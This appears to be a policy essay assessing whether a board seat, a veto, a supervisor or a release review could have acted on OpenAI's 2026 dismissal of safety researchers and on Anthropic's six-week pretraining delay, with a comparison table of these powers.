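On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had shared.

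OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had objected to how he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and they worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

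Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. OpenAI must be able to fire people who leak secrets, even to a friendly evaluator, but it could also use a loose secrecy rule to fire staff who tell evaluators things it doesn't want them to hear. So the fair test is whether anyone independent of management could have examined the evidence before the three lost their jobs, regardless of what that person would have concluded.

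The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies only after the dismissals had been in the news for a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The committee's known powers cover safeguards and releases, not staff.

A government director might not have learned of the dismissal any sooner, since dismissals at this level seldom reach the board. But the director could have asked afterwards to see the investigation, and the other directors would have found it awkward to refuse. This is one of the few cases where a single board seat looks useful.

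Adding the dismissal of safety staff to the decisions a regulator can veto would be a bad idea. An official who could block dismissals at OpenAI could protect an informant or a political ally, and the company might have to keep employing someone who really had leaked its secrets.

A supervisor would have been better placed. METR is a private nonprofit, so an OpenAI employee who talks to it depends largely on the company's own policies for protection. Federal law, by contrast, forbids a bank to dismiss an employee for reporting a possible violation of the law to its regulator. A law that put supervisors inside AI developers could protect employees who talk to them in the same way, and could require companies to notify the supervisors before dismissing anyone who has dealt with them. The supervisor would then have known in time and could have demanded the evidence, and would have had a strong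 reason to do so, since supervisors depend on what staff tell them.

Balesni's case is harder because it involved other companies. Material that helps rivals agree on a safety standard can look to an employer like a leak to competitors. A regulator could publish rules on what safety information staff may share and with whom. This would protect careful employees and make real leaks easier to prove.

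### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the plan includes moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

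No American authority had clear power to order this, and the EU's AI Act only gives officials notice of a large training run. Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block internal training as well as releases. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports that power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but expects "many huge problems" with it.

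If the law had existed, a veto holder or a supervisor would have known about the run in advance but would probably have let it start. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth after a public scandal, whereas nothing had gone wrong here. An official who wanted to delay the run could have cited METR's finding, a few weeks earlier, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. But any official who held up an American training run would have been accused of helping China. A government director could have proposed a delay but would have had only one vote. A release reviewer could not have acted yet because there was no model to review.

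A public authority ordering a pause could also have got it wrong. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was calling the natural gap before the next one a pause. There's no public evidence for that, and an evaluator on site could check it. But companies start their runs at different times, so a six-week ban on new runs would badly hurt a developer about to begin and do no harm to one that had just finished.

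The six-week delay might not gain much time either. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay doesn't stop research, and presumably much of what Anthropic learns in the meantime will go into the later run. The group's modelling suggests that restricting how companies use their new models would achieve far more. If a developer always waited 14 days before using a new model for AI research, as Anthropic has promised to try, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would come about two months later. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

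The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so a low estimate for Anthropic's delay suits its argument. The estimate also leaves out much of the point of the delay, because a model whose weights are harder to steal is safer even if it arrives only two days late. If six weeks of security work slows progress so little, competition is a weaker excuse for skipping it, although a product launch might be delayed longer. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have helped.

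Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those estimates, an order covering every American developer would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged but could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any such lead, and would therefore require an international agreement.

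States might be able to act before Congress does. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so a California rule could reach most of the frontier AI companies in the United States.

### Information, authority and competition

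The table gives the judgement for each power, on the assumptions above.

| Decision | Power | Known in time? | Authority? | Likely to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Minority seat | Very unlikely | No | Could ask questions |
| OpenAI's internal tests | Veto | Unlikely | Only if the list covers restarting tests | Unlikely |
| OpenAI's internal tests | Supervisor | Possibly | Yes | Yes, but perhaps too late |
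| OpenAI's internal tests | Release review | No | No | Only against a later model |
| The dismissals | Minority seat | Doubtful | No | Would probably ask for a review |
| The dismissals | Veto | Only if listed | Only if listed, which would be unwise | Depends on the official's politics |
| The dismissals | Supervisor | Yes, if the law requires notice | Could demand evidence and punish retaliation | Probably |
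| The dismissals | Release review | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | Minority seat | Probably | No | Could propose a delay |
| Anthropic's training delay | Veto | Yes | Yes, at companies that issued the share | Unlikely without an incident |
| Anthropic's training delay | Supervisor | Yes | Yes, at every company, if the law covers training | Unlikely without an incident |
| Anthropic's training delay | Release review | No | No | No |

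OpenAI's tests continued mainly because the company lacked information. It could have stopped them on any day between May and July, and giving someone else the power to stop them would have made no difference unless that person understood the logs. Commercial pressure may have discouraged staff from looking harder, but nobody has shown that it did.

The dismissals showed a gap in authority. Managers had the results of their investigation beforehand, and the researchers knew what they had shared. But as far as the public record shows, nobody independent of management had the right to weigh the two accounts before managers acted. The dismissals can also leave directors, supervisors and evaluators with less information, because they all rely on employees who are willing to talk.

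Anthropic had the facts and authority to delay its own run, but no power to delay anyone else's. The company has said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. A government director on Anthropic's board, or an official with a veto only at Anthropic, would also have no power over other developers. Government representatives on several companies' boards would risk an antitrust suit if they arranged a joint delay. A binding rule for all developers avoids that risk.

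Even a supervisor with power over every developer would probably have waited for an accident before stopping a training run. Legislators could avoid this delay by setting the trigger in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading once prices move past a set level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. An AI law might forbid any developer to begin a large run until hired attackers had tried and failed to steal the weights of its current model. Officials wouldn't have to predict how dangerous the next model would be, and the rule would treat a company about to start a run the same as its rivals. This approach would do much less for alignment, because no alignment test yet gives such a clear result.
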